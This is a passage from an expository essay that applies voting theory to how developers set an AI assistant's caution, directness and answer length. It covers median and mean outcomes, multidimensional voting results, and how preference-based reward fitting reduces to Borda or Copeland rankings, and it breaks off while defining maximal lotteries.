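The median does much better when the population is merely lopsided. In an exponential distribution, for example, most users want low settings and progressively fewer want higher ones. The median lies about 0.31 standard deviations below the mean, so the average squared loss at the median is only 9 per cent above the minimum. If most users' preferences form one broad group with a tail on one side, choosing the median probably loses little welfare, even if squared loss is correct.

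How much a doubled loss matters depends on the size of the losses compared with everything else users get from the assistant. If each of the five users would have a utility of 100 at her ideal point, average utility is 89 at the median and 90 at the mean. If each would have a utility of only 15 at her ideal point, the averages would be 4 and 5, so the same 10 per cent difference in loss would matter far more.

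The factor of two also depends on users having equal stakes. If the administrator's squared distance counts a hundred times as much as anyone else's, the weighted total is 4,906 at the median and about 221 at the best setting, which is now close to 9.7. The median's loss is then about 22 times the minimum, and the ratio would rise further if the administrator's stakes were higher.

### Symmetric ideal points

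If users' ideal points are symmetric about some centre, a developer may not need to know whether loss grows with distance, squared distance or something in between. The mean and the median are then both at the centre, and the centre gives the highest welfare under any loss that is the same for everyone, depends only on distance from the ideal point, and is convex, meaning that each further step away adds at least as much loss as the step before.

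The proof compares the centre, c, with a coin toss between c − h and c + h, two settings equally far from it. A user with convex loss never prefers the toss, because she gains no more from a move towards her ideal point than she loses from an equal move away from it. This holds for every user, so average welfare is at least as high at c as under the toss. Since the ideal points are symmetric about c, average welfare is the same at c − h and c + h, and therefore the same under the toss. So c is at least as good as either setting, and since h can be any distance, no other setting is better.

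For example, suppose users want settings of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The setting 5 wins the vote and minimises both the total distance and the total squared distance from users' preferred settings. It would also minimise total loss if each user's loss were the cube of the distance, or if users didn't mind the first step away from their preferred setting but minded every further one.

Without convexity, symmetry and single-peaked preferences do not guarantee that the median setting maximises total utility. Suppose 50 users want a caution setting of 2, another 50 want 8, and one wants 5. Each user's utility is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between the setting and her ideal, so she gets 1 at her ideal, 0.1 three steps away and about 0.03 six steps away. The median, 5, beats every other setting in a majority vote. Against 2, for instance, it gets the votes of the 50 users who want 8 and the one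 who wants 5. But total utility at 5 is only 11, because that one user gets 1 and the other hundred get 0.1 each. At either 2 or 8, 50 users get 1 each and the total is about 51.5.

The vote goes wrong because a compromise gives people on both sides almost no benefit. Those who want 8 prefer 5 to 2 by only about 0.07 each, while those who want 2 lose 0.9 each if the setting is 5 instead. As in the vote about tables, a narrow majority with little at stake outvotes a large minority with much more at stake, and this can happen even when preferences are single-peaked.

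Convexity fails here only because the two camps are so far apart. Each user's loss is convex within about 0.58 of a step of her ideal point and flattens out further away. If the camps wanted 4.5 and 5.5 instead, the median setting of 5 would give the highest total utility, 81, compared with about 76 at 4.5.

It seems plausible that small deviations from the level of caution a user wants are barely noticeable and larger ones are increasingly annoying, but that once the assistant is useless to her, further changes can't make it much worse. If so, the median works well when users disagree moderately, but poorly when two camps each find the middle useless.

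Developers can test for this with gambles like those in the definition of cardinal utility. They could ask a user whose ideal point is 2 whether she would rather have 5 for certain or a coin toss between 2 and 8. If her loss equals distance, she is indifferent, because both options have an average loss of 3. If her loss is squared distance, she prefers 5, which has a loss of 9, to the toss, which has an average loss of 18. If her utility is 1/(1 + d²), she much prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of about 0.51, compared with 0.1 for the certain setting. The answers would be rough, but even a small sample might show whether users regard the middle of the scale as a compromise or as a failure.

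Two camps also bring out the difference between the median and the mean. Renault and Trannoy suggest averaging votes on a quantity such as public spending instead of following the majority, and use a population with two peaks to illustrate the idea. Suppose 51 users want a setting of 2 and 50 want 8. The median is 2 and the mean is just under 5. If one user changed her mind from 2 to 8, the median would jump to 8 while the mean would hardly move, which makes averaging look attractive. But whether it improves welfare depends on the loss:

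| Measure | At the median, 2 | At the mean, about 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance (lower is better) | 300 | 303 |
| Total squared distance (lower is better) | 1,800 | 909 |
| Total utility if each user gets 1/(1 + d²) (higher is better) | 52.4 | 10.1 |

If loss equals distance, choosing the median or the average makes little difference. If loss equals squared distance, averaging nearly halves the loss compared with the median. If users have little use for a compromise, averaging loses four-fifths of total utility. The 101 ideal points are the same in all three rows, so the developer cannot learn which row applies by polling users about their favourite settings.

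### Bowen and the supply of public goods

Even before Black's theorem appeared, economists had asked whether the winner of a vote is also the best choice. Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, studied public goods, such as parks or street lighting, of which everyone gets the same amount. A shared behaviour policy is similar because it is the same for everyone. Bowen considered votes on the total amount of a public good and on whether to add to the existing amount.

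Suppose five households share a park and split its cost equally. One more hectare would cost 50 a year, or 10 each. The most each household would pay for that hectare, its marginal rate of substitution, is 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 respectively. The median household would pay exactly its share, so no majority would vote for a larger or smaller park. The five amounts add up to 50, the cost of the hectare, so the park is also the efficient size. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto efficient, if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off, even with payments between the parties.

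The example illustrates Bowen's theorem, that majority voting is efficient if voters pay equal shares of the cost and their marginal rates of substitution are symmetrically distributed. If the keenest household would pay 34 for the next hectare instead of 14, the median stays at 10 and the vote has the same result. But the next hectare is now worth 70 to the households together and still costs 50, so the result is no longer efficient. Cesi (2022) states the general condition that the amount chosen by vote is efficient only if the median voter's marginal rate of substitution equals the mean. This is the same comparison of median and mean as in the vote between two behaviours, where d is now what a household would pay for the next hectare minus its share of the cost.

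Incomes are rarely symmetric, since most people earn less than the average and a few earn far more. In *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, which first appeared in 1979, Bergstrom (1981) formalised and generalised Bowen's theorem. He showed that majority voting is inefficient when the income distribution is lopsided, even if everyone has the same tastes and pays the same tax.

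Suppose the five households have incomes of 20, 25, 30, 45 and 130 thousand. They like parks equally, but the amount each would pay for another hectare is proportional to its income and inversely proportional to the park's size. With equal taxes, each household's ideal park size is then proportional to its income, say 2, 2.5, 3, 4.5 and 13 hectares. The vote results in the median, 3 hectares, but the efficient size is the mean, 5 hectares.

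Bergstrom proposed keeping the vote but changing the taxes. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had proposed taxing each person according to her own marginal valuation, so that everyone would want the same amount, but this requires knowing how much each person values the good. Bergstrom's "pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium" instead bases taxes on income and other characteristics that a government can observe, and for a certain class of societies the majority's choice is then efficient. In the park example, taxes proportional to income are enough. The richest household values each hectare 6.5 times as highly as the poorest and would pay 6.5 times as much for it, so both want 5 hectares, as do the other three households.

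An efficient park doesn't necessarily maximise welfare. Efficiency depends on what people would pay, and the richest household can pay more than all the others put together. Suppose instead that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, as with logarithmic utility. Each household then gets the same utility from another hectare, but the equal tax hurts the poorer ones more. If the taxes are small compared with incomes, average utility is highest with a park of about 3.3 hectares. The majority's choice of 3 is closer to this than the efficient size of 5. A developer could make the same mistake by inferring how much users care from what they would pay for an assistant, because this would give wealthy users more influence without measuring anyone's utility.

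### Symmetry on a different scale

The logarithm moved the best outcome close to the median for a general reason. Salas and Rodríguez (2013) found in *Popular support for social evaluation functions* that majority votes between income distributions agree with a utilitarian ranking when the same increasing transformation makes all the distributions symmetric. For example, a lognormal distribution has a long tail of high incomes, but replacing each income with its logarithm produces a symmetric bell curve.

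If we treat transformed income as a person's utility, utilities have a symmetric distribution, so the average utility equals that of the person with the median income. The distribution with the higher median income therefore gives higher welfare. A majority also prefers it, provided that people keep their places in the income ranking. If we pair each person with someone equally far from the middle of the ranking on the other side, their two gains in utility average out to the median person's gain. The gains are therefore symmetric about that amount, so most people gain if the median person does.

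An earlier working paper, *Popular support for egalitarian social welfare* (2010), has a version of the result for concave transformations, under which an extra pound is worth less the richer someone is. Both papers find that the symmetry condition generally passes statistical tests in data from 116 countries, and conclude that median income is a good proxy for welfare.

This is weaker support for majority voting than it may appear. Salas and Rodríguez derive the welfare measure's aversion to inequality from the transformation that makes incomes symmetric. The shape of the income distribution therefore determines how much an extra pound is worth to the rich and to the poor, and nobody has measured whether people's utilities follow that pattern. The result shows that majority voting can agree with a reasonable measure of welfare, but we don't know whether that measure is the right one.

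The same idea applies to behaviour policies, because the numbers on a scale are often arbitrary. Suppose five users want answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. The median is 200 and the mean is 310, so 310 is best under squared loss in words. But the difference between 50 and 100 words may matter to users about as much as that between 400 and 800. If equal ratios matter equally, the natural scale is logarithmic, which spaces the ideal points evenly around 200. An answer of 200 words then gives the highest welfare under any common convex loss, including squared loss.

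On the caution scale, too, the gap between mean and median may come from how the developer numbered the settings. If each doubling of the number matters equally, minimising squared loss on the logarithmic scale gives a best setting of 2.99 for ideal points of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, almost exactly the median of 3. Renumbering the settings in the same order can change the mean considerably, but it never changes the winner of a vote. A developer therefore needs evidence that equal steps on her scale matter equally to users before she replaces the median with the mean.

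## Many options and several dimensions

Black's theorem applies only when the options lie on a line. Suppose the developer must also choose how directly the assistant disagrees with users, from 0 (it lets their mistakes pass) to 10 (it contradicts them bluntly). Each policy is then a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane, and there may be no user in the middle.

Take three users. In the order (caution, directness), the nurse wants (2, 2), the parent wants (8, 2) and the programmer wants (5, 8). Each user's loss is the squared straight-line distance from her ideal point, so a policy that misses by 3 on caution and 2 on directness costs her 9 + 4 = 13. The developer has drafted three policies:

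| | X: (3, 1) | Y: (8, 4) | Z: (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's loss | 2 | 40 | 26 |
| Parent's loss | 26 | 4 | 50 |
| Programmer's loss | 53 | 25 | 5 |

The parent and the programmer prefer Y to X. The nurse and the parent prefer X to Z. But the nurse and the programmer prefer Z to Y, so each policy loses to one of the others and there is no Condorcet winner. Majority preferences form a cycle even though every user has a consistent ranking and prefers policies closer to their own ideal.

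If the developer holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy, the policy that enters last wins. Total loss is 69 under Y and 81 under X or Z, so users get the best of the three only if Y enters last. One way to resolve a cycle is to draw the policy at random with carefully chosen probabilities. This method, called maximal lotteries, comes up again with preference-based training.

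### The middle from every direction

Some populations do have a Condorcet winner in two or more dimensions. Suppose that, for every straight line through a policy m, at least half of the users lie on the line or to one side, and at least half lie on it or to the other side. Then m is a median in every direction, and Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich showed in 1972 that no other policy can defeat it.

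To see why, suppose users vote between m and a rival x. Each user votes for whichever is closer, so the boundary between the two camps is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from m to x. At least half of the users are on the parallel line through m or on the side of it away from x, and all of them are closer to m than to x. With an odd number of users, at least half is a majority, so m wins.

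In 1967, Charles Plott found a simple way to recognise such a point. A point m is such a point if one user's ideal point is at m and the others can be paired so that the two members of each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from m. Any line through m then either separates the two members of a pair or passes through both. When only one user is at m, the pairing is also necessary.

For example, suppose five users want (5, 5), (2, 4), (8, 6), (3, 9) and (6, 3). Seen from (5, 5), the second and third users are in opposite directions, and so are the fourth and fifth. So (5, 5) beats every other policy on the map. If loss equals distance, it also gives the highest welfare, because the combined distance to two users is smallest on the segment between them, and (5, 5) lies on both pairs' segments. But the users in a pair needn't be equally far from (5, 5), and here the fourth is twice as far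 away as the fifth. This pulls the mean to (4.8, 5.4), which is slightly better than (5, 5) under squared loss.

A small change in one user's preferences can also eliminate the Condorcet winner. If the user at (8, 6) moves to (8, 7), the policy (4.9, 5.2) beats (5, 5) by three votes to two, and no policy on the map is a Condorcet winner.

Large populations can satisfy the condition without exact pairs. A Gaussian population, the two-dimensional version of a bell curve, looks the same after a half turn about its centre. The half turn swaps the two sides of any line through the centre, so each side holds half of the users and the centre is a median in every direction. The same is true of any rotationally symmetric population, one that looks the same after a turn of any size. Deviations in opposite directions cancel, so the centre is also the mean, if the population has one. The argument about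 convex loss on a single scale also applies here, so the centre gives the highest welfare.

### Where a chain of votes can lead

For most sets of ideal points, no single point is a median in every direction. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if there is no such point and users prefer policies closer to their ideal points, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, with each new policy beating the one before. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a much wider class of smooth preferences.

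Three votes are enough to do serious damage to the nurse, the parent and the programmer. The chain below starts from their mean, which minimises total squared loss:

| Policy | Nurse's loss | Parent's loss | Programmer's loss | Who votes for it over the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 13 | 13 | 16 | |
| (5, 1) | 10 | 10 | 49 | Nurse and parent |
| (10, 4) | 68 | 8 | 41 | Parent and programmer |
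| (0, 9) | 53 | 113 | 26 | Nurse and programmer |

Each step has a two-thirds majority, yet all three users end up worse off than they started. Their average loss rises from 14 to 64.

The theorem shows that such chains exist, not that a developer will end up following one. For that to happen, someone has to pick the proposals, and the users have to vote on each without looking ahead. Still, a developer who keeps testing a new version against the current one, and adopts it whenever most users prefer it, can't assume that a long run of wins has made anyone better off.

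### A supermajority that protects the mean

Requiring more than a bare majority for any change can prevent this drift. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which no policy can win a 64 per cent majority against the mean voter's ideal point, however many dimensions there are.

As Gershkov and colleagues summarise it, the result holds for a large population if the density of ideal points is log-concave, though some weaker forms of concavity also work. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. Such a density has a single peak or plateau, and its tails thin out at least as fast as those of an exponential distribution. Bell curves qualify, as does a population spread evenly over a triangle or a disc, but a population split into two separate camps does not.

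The figure of 64 per cent comes from the largest share of such a population that can lie on one side of a line through the mean. This share matters because the supporters of a rival policy all lie on one side of some such line. Only users' positions measured at right angles to the line matter, so the problem reduces to one dimension. Caplin and Nalebuff's proof uses a theorem of Prékopa and Borell, which implies that the one-dimensional distribution and F(t), the share of users below t, are both log-concave.

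The rest of the argument is short. If we line users up by position, F rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the average of log F across users is the average of log u for u between 0 and 1, which is −1. Since log F is concave, its value at the mean position is at least as high as its average. Therefore

log F(mean) ≥ −1, and so F(mean) ≥ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

The same reasoning applied in the opposite direction shows that at least 1/e of users, about 37 per cent, also lie on the other side. A rival can therefore win at most 1 − 1/e of the vote, about 63.2 per cent. An exponentially distributed population reaches this limit, with 63.2 per cent of users below the mean. If users are spread evenly over a triangle, no rival gets more than five-ninths of the vote, about 56 per cent.

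The rule protects a good policy once it is in place, but a bad policy also survives, even if 60 per cent of users want to replace it. It is also unclear how to reach the mean. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016), in *The Dimensions of Consensus*, an earlier version of their paper on multiple issues, object that with a finite number of voters, no procedure that gives people a reason to report their preferences honestly would produce the mean.

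### Voting on one dimension at a time

Legislatures usually avoid cycles by taking decisions separately. The developer could likewise hold one vote on caution and another on directness. Under squared loss, the level of caution a user wants doesn't depend on how direct the assistant is, so her preferences on each scale are single-peaked and Black's theorem applies to each. The result is the median on each scale, which is caution 5 and directness 2 for the three users.

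No majority wants to change either number alone. A majority would still prefer (6, 3), which changes both, but users never vote on that proposal when they decide each number separately. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that dividing decisions among committees creates stability in this way. Separate votes become harder to use when the dimensions interact, for example if a user wants blunter corrections only when the assistant gives few warnings.

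The total squared loss is 54 at (5, 2) and 42 at the mean. The single-scale limit of twice the minimum loss holds in each dimension, so it also holds for the total.

Gershkov and colleagues found that the developer can often do better by changing what people vote on. Their example is a 1974 reform, when the US Congress stopped building up its budget one programme at a time and began to set total spending first. For the assistant, users could vote on the sum of caution and directness, which roughly measures how much the assistant resists the user, and on caution minus directness, which measures whether it does so by hedging or by contradicting. The three users' preferred sums are 4, 10 and 13, and their preferred differences are 0, 6 and −3. The medians are 10 and 0, so caution and directness are both set to 5, and total loss falls from 54 to 45.

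On the map, voting on sums and differences rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The mean stays where it is, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Medians don't add this way, so the rotation moves the outcome of the vote, sometimes closer to the mean.

Suppose users' ideal points on both dimensions follow the same exponential distribution, independently of each other. Voting on each dimension separately then gives an average squared loss about 9 per cent above the minimum, as on a single scale. Voting on the sum and the difference instead cuts the excess to about 3 per cent. The difference between two independent quantities with the same distribution is symmetric, so its median equals its mean, and only the vote on the sum can miss the best outcome.

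### The 88 per cent guarantee

This symmetry also gives a guarantee for a class of populations. Let σ be the standard deviation of ideal points in each dimension. If the two dimensions are independent and share a log-concave distribution, their sum, rescaled to have standard deviation σ, is also log-concave. Gershkov and colleagues limit the gap between its mean and median by combining two results from probability theory: the gap times the height of the density at the median is at most about 0.153, and that height is at least 0.289/σ. The gap is therefore at most 0.53σ, and its square at most 0.28σ².

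The average loss is lowest at the mean, where it is σ² in each dimension, or 2σ² in total. Voting on the sum and the difference adds at most 0.28σ², so the loss is at most 1.14 times the minimum. In the paper's terms, welfare is at least 1/1.14, or 88 per cent, of the best possible.

Weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees, all for squared loss and very large populations:

| Assumption about ideal points | What users vote on | Highest possible loss, relative to the minimum |
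|---|---|---|
| None | Original dimensions | 2 |
| A single peak in each dimension | Original dimensions | 1.6 |
| Independent dimensions with the same distribution | Sum and difference | 1.5 |
| The same, with a log-concave density | Sum and difference | 1.14 |

In the log-concave case, the guarantee improves with the number of dimensions and approaches 100 per cent. But voting on sums and differences isn't always better than voting on each dimension separately. In one counterexample, the ideal point on each dimension is 0, 0.45 or 1, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The median and mean of each dimension are almost equal, so separate votes give a loss only 0.1 per cent above the minimum. Voting on the sum and the difference gives a loss about 2.5 per cent above the minimum. If both dimensions follow the same distribution and users who want more of one always want more of the other,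 the two methods give the same result.

Caution and directness probably do not meet the conditions. Independence would mean that a user's wishes about warnings do not help predict her wishes about corrections. The two sets of wishes would have the same distribution only by coincidence, and the stakes would also have to be equal. The guarantee seems more credible for several settings of the same kind, such as the length of answers in different subjects. A developer who chooses the issues also influences the outcome. The three users end up with a directness of 2 or 5 depending on the ballot, although they vote honestly on both ballots and their preferences do not change.

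### When the Condorcet winner maximises welfare

These results all measure loss by distance. Pivato asks more generally when a finite list of options has a Condorcet winner that also maximises total welfare. He shows that it is enough for users' utilities to be "reasonable" for every pair of options on the list, meaning that the mean and median differences in users' utility between the two options are on the same side of zero.

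This follows because every majority vote then agrees with the ranking by average utility, and averages can't form a cycle because they are numbers. So the option with the highest average beats all the others. Any cycle must therefore contain at least one vote whose winner doesn't give higher welfare than its loser. In the cycle above, Z beats Y even though total loss is 81 under Z and 69 under Y.

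With seven options there are 21 pairs, and the condition has to hold for all of them. As with a single pair, a large population will probably meet it if users' utilities are drawn independently from a reasonable distribution, such as a multivariate normal in which no two options have the same mean. In a large sample, the average and median utility differences for each pair are close to those of the distribution, so their signs agree too.

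Pivato also works out how large the population must be. With seven options and 10,000 users, the condition holds with a probability of at least 97.5 per cent if every pair of options meets two requirements: at least 60 per cent of the distribution favours the better option, and the mean utility difference is at least about a third of its standard deviation. For differences a tenth as large, with correspondingly narrower majorities, his formula requires about a million users to reach the same probability. But when two options are that close, choosing the worse one reduces welfare only slightly.

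Pivato proves similar results for users with ideal points in a multidimensional space. The results hold if the points come from a Gaussian distribution and loss is squared distance, or if they come from any continuous, rotationally symmetric distribution and loss is strictly convex. In a large enough sample of users, the option nearest the centre almost certainly beats every other option in a majority vote and gives the highest welfare.

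This is consistent with Plott's condition, even though a random sample of users will practically never form exact pairs. Exact pairs matter only if every point on the map can be proposed as an alternative. In a large sample from a symmetric population, the policies that defeat the centre tend to be very close to it, and a short list is unlikely to include them. Cycles are therefore a smaller danger for a developer who chooses among five drafted policies than for one who adjusts two sliders by repeated votes.

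### What breaks the agreement

Pivato concedes that users may not be independent draws, because people in the same community often want similar things, and he cites evidence from elections against assuming independence. Weak correlations do no harm as long as sample averages and medians still converge, but strong ones can. If a million users belong to five communities and everyone within a community thinks alike, they are no more reliable a sample than five people.

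A cohesive group with strong preferences is a worse problem, because it can make the distribution itself unreasonable. Suppose a voice assistant must wait a short, medium or long time before it treats a pause as the end of a question. Most users find a short wait slightly more convenient, but one in ten stammers, and a short wait cuts these users off. Their utilities are as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
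|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of users | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 10% who stammer | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.585 | 0.46 |

The short wait is a Condorcet winner, beating each alternative with nine-tenths of the vote, but the medium wait gives higher welfare. As in the vote about tables, a larger population won't change this.

The group has this effect because its members all want the same change. Suppose instead that only half of them stammer, and the other half need quick replies so badly that their utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0. Just as many users feel strongly, but their gains and losses from a longer wait largely cancel. The short wait, which the vote selects, then has the highest average utility, 0.59.

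If only a few pairs fail the condition, Pivato suggests Copeland's rule, which picks the option with the highest number of majority wins minus losses. He expects this option to be close to the best one if the failures are independent and mostly affect near ties, but he leaves the question open. Failures caused by a cohesive group don't fit either assumption, because the group pushes many votes in the same direction and the welfare at stake can be large.

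Pivato proposes first surveying a representative sample about how strong their preferences are, to test whether the population is reasonable, and holding a vote only if the sample passes. Although the survey would already suggest which option is best, a vote also includes everyone outside the sample and gives users less reason to exaggerate. The survey has to be large enough to include the people who care most. About 12 per cent of random samples of 20 users would include nobody who stammers, and the short wait would then look like the best choice.

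## What preference-based training adds up

Most developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them and train the assistant to score highly on it, without holding any of these votes. The fitting step has to combine conflicting preferences, so it works like a voting rule, though it isn't majority rule.

Suppose five users ask whether they can drink wine with a painkiller. The assistant could answer plainly (A), answer with a short warning (B) or refuse (C). Three users rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the median user's favourite on the scale from plain to cautious. If users compare each pair of answers equally often and reliably pick the one they prefer, standard training gives B the highest score.

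### Why scores follow Borda

Take one prompt and a list of candidate answers. Let D(y) be how often the developer samples answer y for comparison, and let P(y, z) be the share of labels that favour y over z, with one half when an answer meets itself. The developer gives each answer a score r(y). Write g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the logistic function. The fitted model then predicts that y beats z with probability g(r(y) − r(z)), and fitting means choosing the scores that maximise the average log-probability of the labels:

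sum over all y and z of D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log g(r(y) − r(z)).

Suppose we raise r(y) slightly. Each comparison that y wins against z becomes more probable under the model, and its log-probability rises at the rate 1 − g(r(y) − r(z)). Each comparison that y loses to z becomes less probable, and its log-probability falls at the rate g(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting the two by P(y, z) and 1 − P(y, z) leaves a net effect of P(y, z) − g(r(y) − r(z)). At the best-fitting scores, these effects must cancel out over all the answers that y meets, so

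average over z of g(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is y's Borda score. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

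In the example, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the other two answers. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70 per cent. C wins 20 per cent overall. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of users prefer A. Because the model gives each answer only one score, it can match each answer's overall win rate but not the result of every pair.

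Training then magnifies the error. If λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained assistant gives B about 21 times as often as A.

The proof makes two idealised assumptions: data is unlimited, so P is known exactly, and each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that if the reward must be a linear function of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality by scoring one answer above another that every user prefers.

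For example, suppose a reward depends only on length. Every annotator prefers a 400-word answer to both a well-phrased 100-word answer and a clumsy 110-word one, and prefers the well-phrased answer to the clumsy one. Because the longest answer wins both its comparisons, training makes the reward rise with length, so the clumsy answer scores higher than the well-phrased one. Real reward models use far richer features, which should make such gross errors rarer, but Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that the failure is not limited to linear rewards. The Borda result therefore describes the target of training, which a particular reward model may miss.

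### Borda, the majority and welfare

With only two answers, Borda and majority rule agree. With three or more they can differ, because a Borda score also depends on how an answer does against the other candidates. B overtakes A because all five users prefer B to C. Whether this raises or lowers welfare depends on utilities that the votes don't show. Both of these sets of utilities fit the five rankings:

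| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warnings are a nuisance** | | | |
| Three users | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two users | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| **Warnings barely matter to most** | | | |
| Three users | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two users | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

In the top half, each majority user loses 0.6 if the assistant gives B instead of A, while each minority user gains only 0.5, so A gives higher welfare. In the bottom half, the majority hardly minds the warning and the minority badly wants it, so B gives higher welfare. If users always pick what they prefer, the labels are the same in both cases. Majority rule therefore picks A both times and Borda picks B both times, so each rule maximises welfare in only one case.

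Borda maximises welfare if every step down every user's ranking lowers utility by the same amount. If each user's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, the average utilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which are also their Borda scores. Equal steps may be a reasonable guess for a developer who knows only the rankings, but adding candidates can easily make that guess wrong. A dozen slightly different refusals would put many steps between B and the worst refusal without making refusals any worse.

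Noise in individual choices can bring Borda closer to welfare. Someone who slightly prefers A will often pick B by mistake or on a whim, while someone who strongly prefers A rarely will, so win rates partly reflect the strength of preferences. When β is small, the chance of picking an answer is roughly 1/2 + βd/4, where d is its advantage in utility. Averaging over users and opposing answers makes the Borda score rise linearly with average utility. With the utilities in the top half of the table, standard training correctly puts A first when β is 1, but puts B first when β is 10. With those in the bottom half, it correctly puts B first in both cases. But noisy choices also bring win rates closer together, so the developer needs more labels to tell them apart.

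Even at a β of 1, the compromise can win when another option has a higher average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The first type gets a utility of 4 from long summaries, 1 from medium ones and 0 from short ones. The second gets 4 from short summaries, 1 from medium ones and 0 from long ones. The third gets 1 from medium summaries and 0 from the others. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, would win a majority vote and are the median user's favourite, but their average utility is 1, compared with 1.33 for both short and long ones. As with the two camps on the caution scale, the compromise wins although it does little for people on either side.

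### Which answers were in the sample

A Borda score also depends on how often the developer samples each candidate. Suppose she samples A and B equally often but varies the share of C, the refusal. A beats B in direct comparisons, but B does better than A against C. Their scores are equal when C makes up a fifth of the sample, so A scores higher if the model that generates candidates refuses 10 per cent of the time, and B scores higher if it refuses 30 per cent of the time. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the dependence on sampling.

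Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much groups of respondents favoured each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons, without removing any. The Borda ranking changed in 306 questions, a fifth of the total, and the top option changed in 136. In half of the 306, moving about 23 per cent of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The exact figures may not carry over to AI assistants, because survey options aren't an assistant's answers and the researchers had to assume a model of choice to turn responses into utilities. But a language model can phrase an answer in many more ways than a survey question has options, and its developer seldom chooses deliberately how often each phrasing appears in comparisons.

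Near-duplicate answers are likely to cause trouble, because a model may produce the same refusal in twenty wordings, and each paraphrase counts as another opponent that B can beat. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, who weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Twenty similar refusals then have roughly the combined weight of one. The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar, and a measure based on wording might treat "take it with wine" and "don't take it with wine" as near-duplicates.

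### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers ask several annotators to label each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. If 60 per cent of labels favour A over B, the reward model is trained on a single label for A. This replaces every P(y, z) in the derivation with 1 or 0. An answer's Borda score then becomes the share of majority contests it wins, and with equal sampling the reward ranks answers by their number of wins. This is Copeland's rule, which Pivato suggested for populations where the majority usually but not always prefers the option with higher welfare.

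In the painkiller example, A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because it is the only answer that wins every contest. The remaining labels all fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly, so moving the scores further apart always improves the fit, and the scores have no finite best values. Training keeps pushing them apart unless the developer stops it or penalises large scores.

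Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this result for majority labels. They also prove that standard training ranks the Condorcet winner first if exactly one annotator labels each pair, since every P(y, z) is then already 1 or 0. They argue that developers usually collect labels this way, and offer the theorem to explain why RLHF works well despite failing many of voting theorists' tests.

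However, with one label per pair, the theorem applies to the labels' Condorcet winner, which may differ from the users'. Suppose a separately chosen random user labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats A, or 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get equal scores. Training therefore puts B first more often than A, even though A is the users' Condorcet winner. If one annotator ranks all the answers to a prompt, as in the procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, the winner is that annotator's favourite.

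More labels per pair make the result more reliable. With three labels, A comes first 42 per cent of the time and B 35 per cent. With 101, A comes first about 96 per cent of the time. A real reward model also generalises across prompts, so it partly pools single labels from many similar questions. This pooling probably moves it back towards Borda, because the pooled labels again show a 60–40 split rather than an outright win for one option.

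Whether majority labels improve welfare depends on the population. They help if warnings are a nuisance but do harm if warnings barely matter to most users. They also discard the size of the majority, which is evidence about welfare, so a 51 per cent majority looks the same as a 99 per cent one. Minority views are lost too, for example when annotators disagree about what counts as toxic. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects nonetheless reduce labels to a majority and regard the lost detail as noise.

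### Drawing answers from a lottery

A reward model can't represent a cycle, since its scores are numbers. Nash learning from human feedback drops the scores and trains on the pairwise results directly. Its name comes from a game in which two players each choose a policy, which may give different answers with different probabilities, and each tries to produce the answer that a random annotator would prefer. The developer looks for a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. For a finite list of answers, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists.

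With one prompt and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. To define it, let the margin M(y, z) be P(y, z) − P(z, y). A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every answer z,

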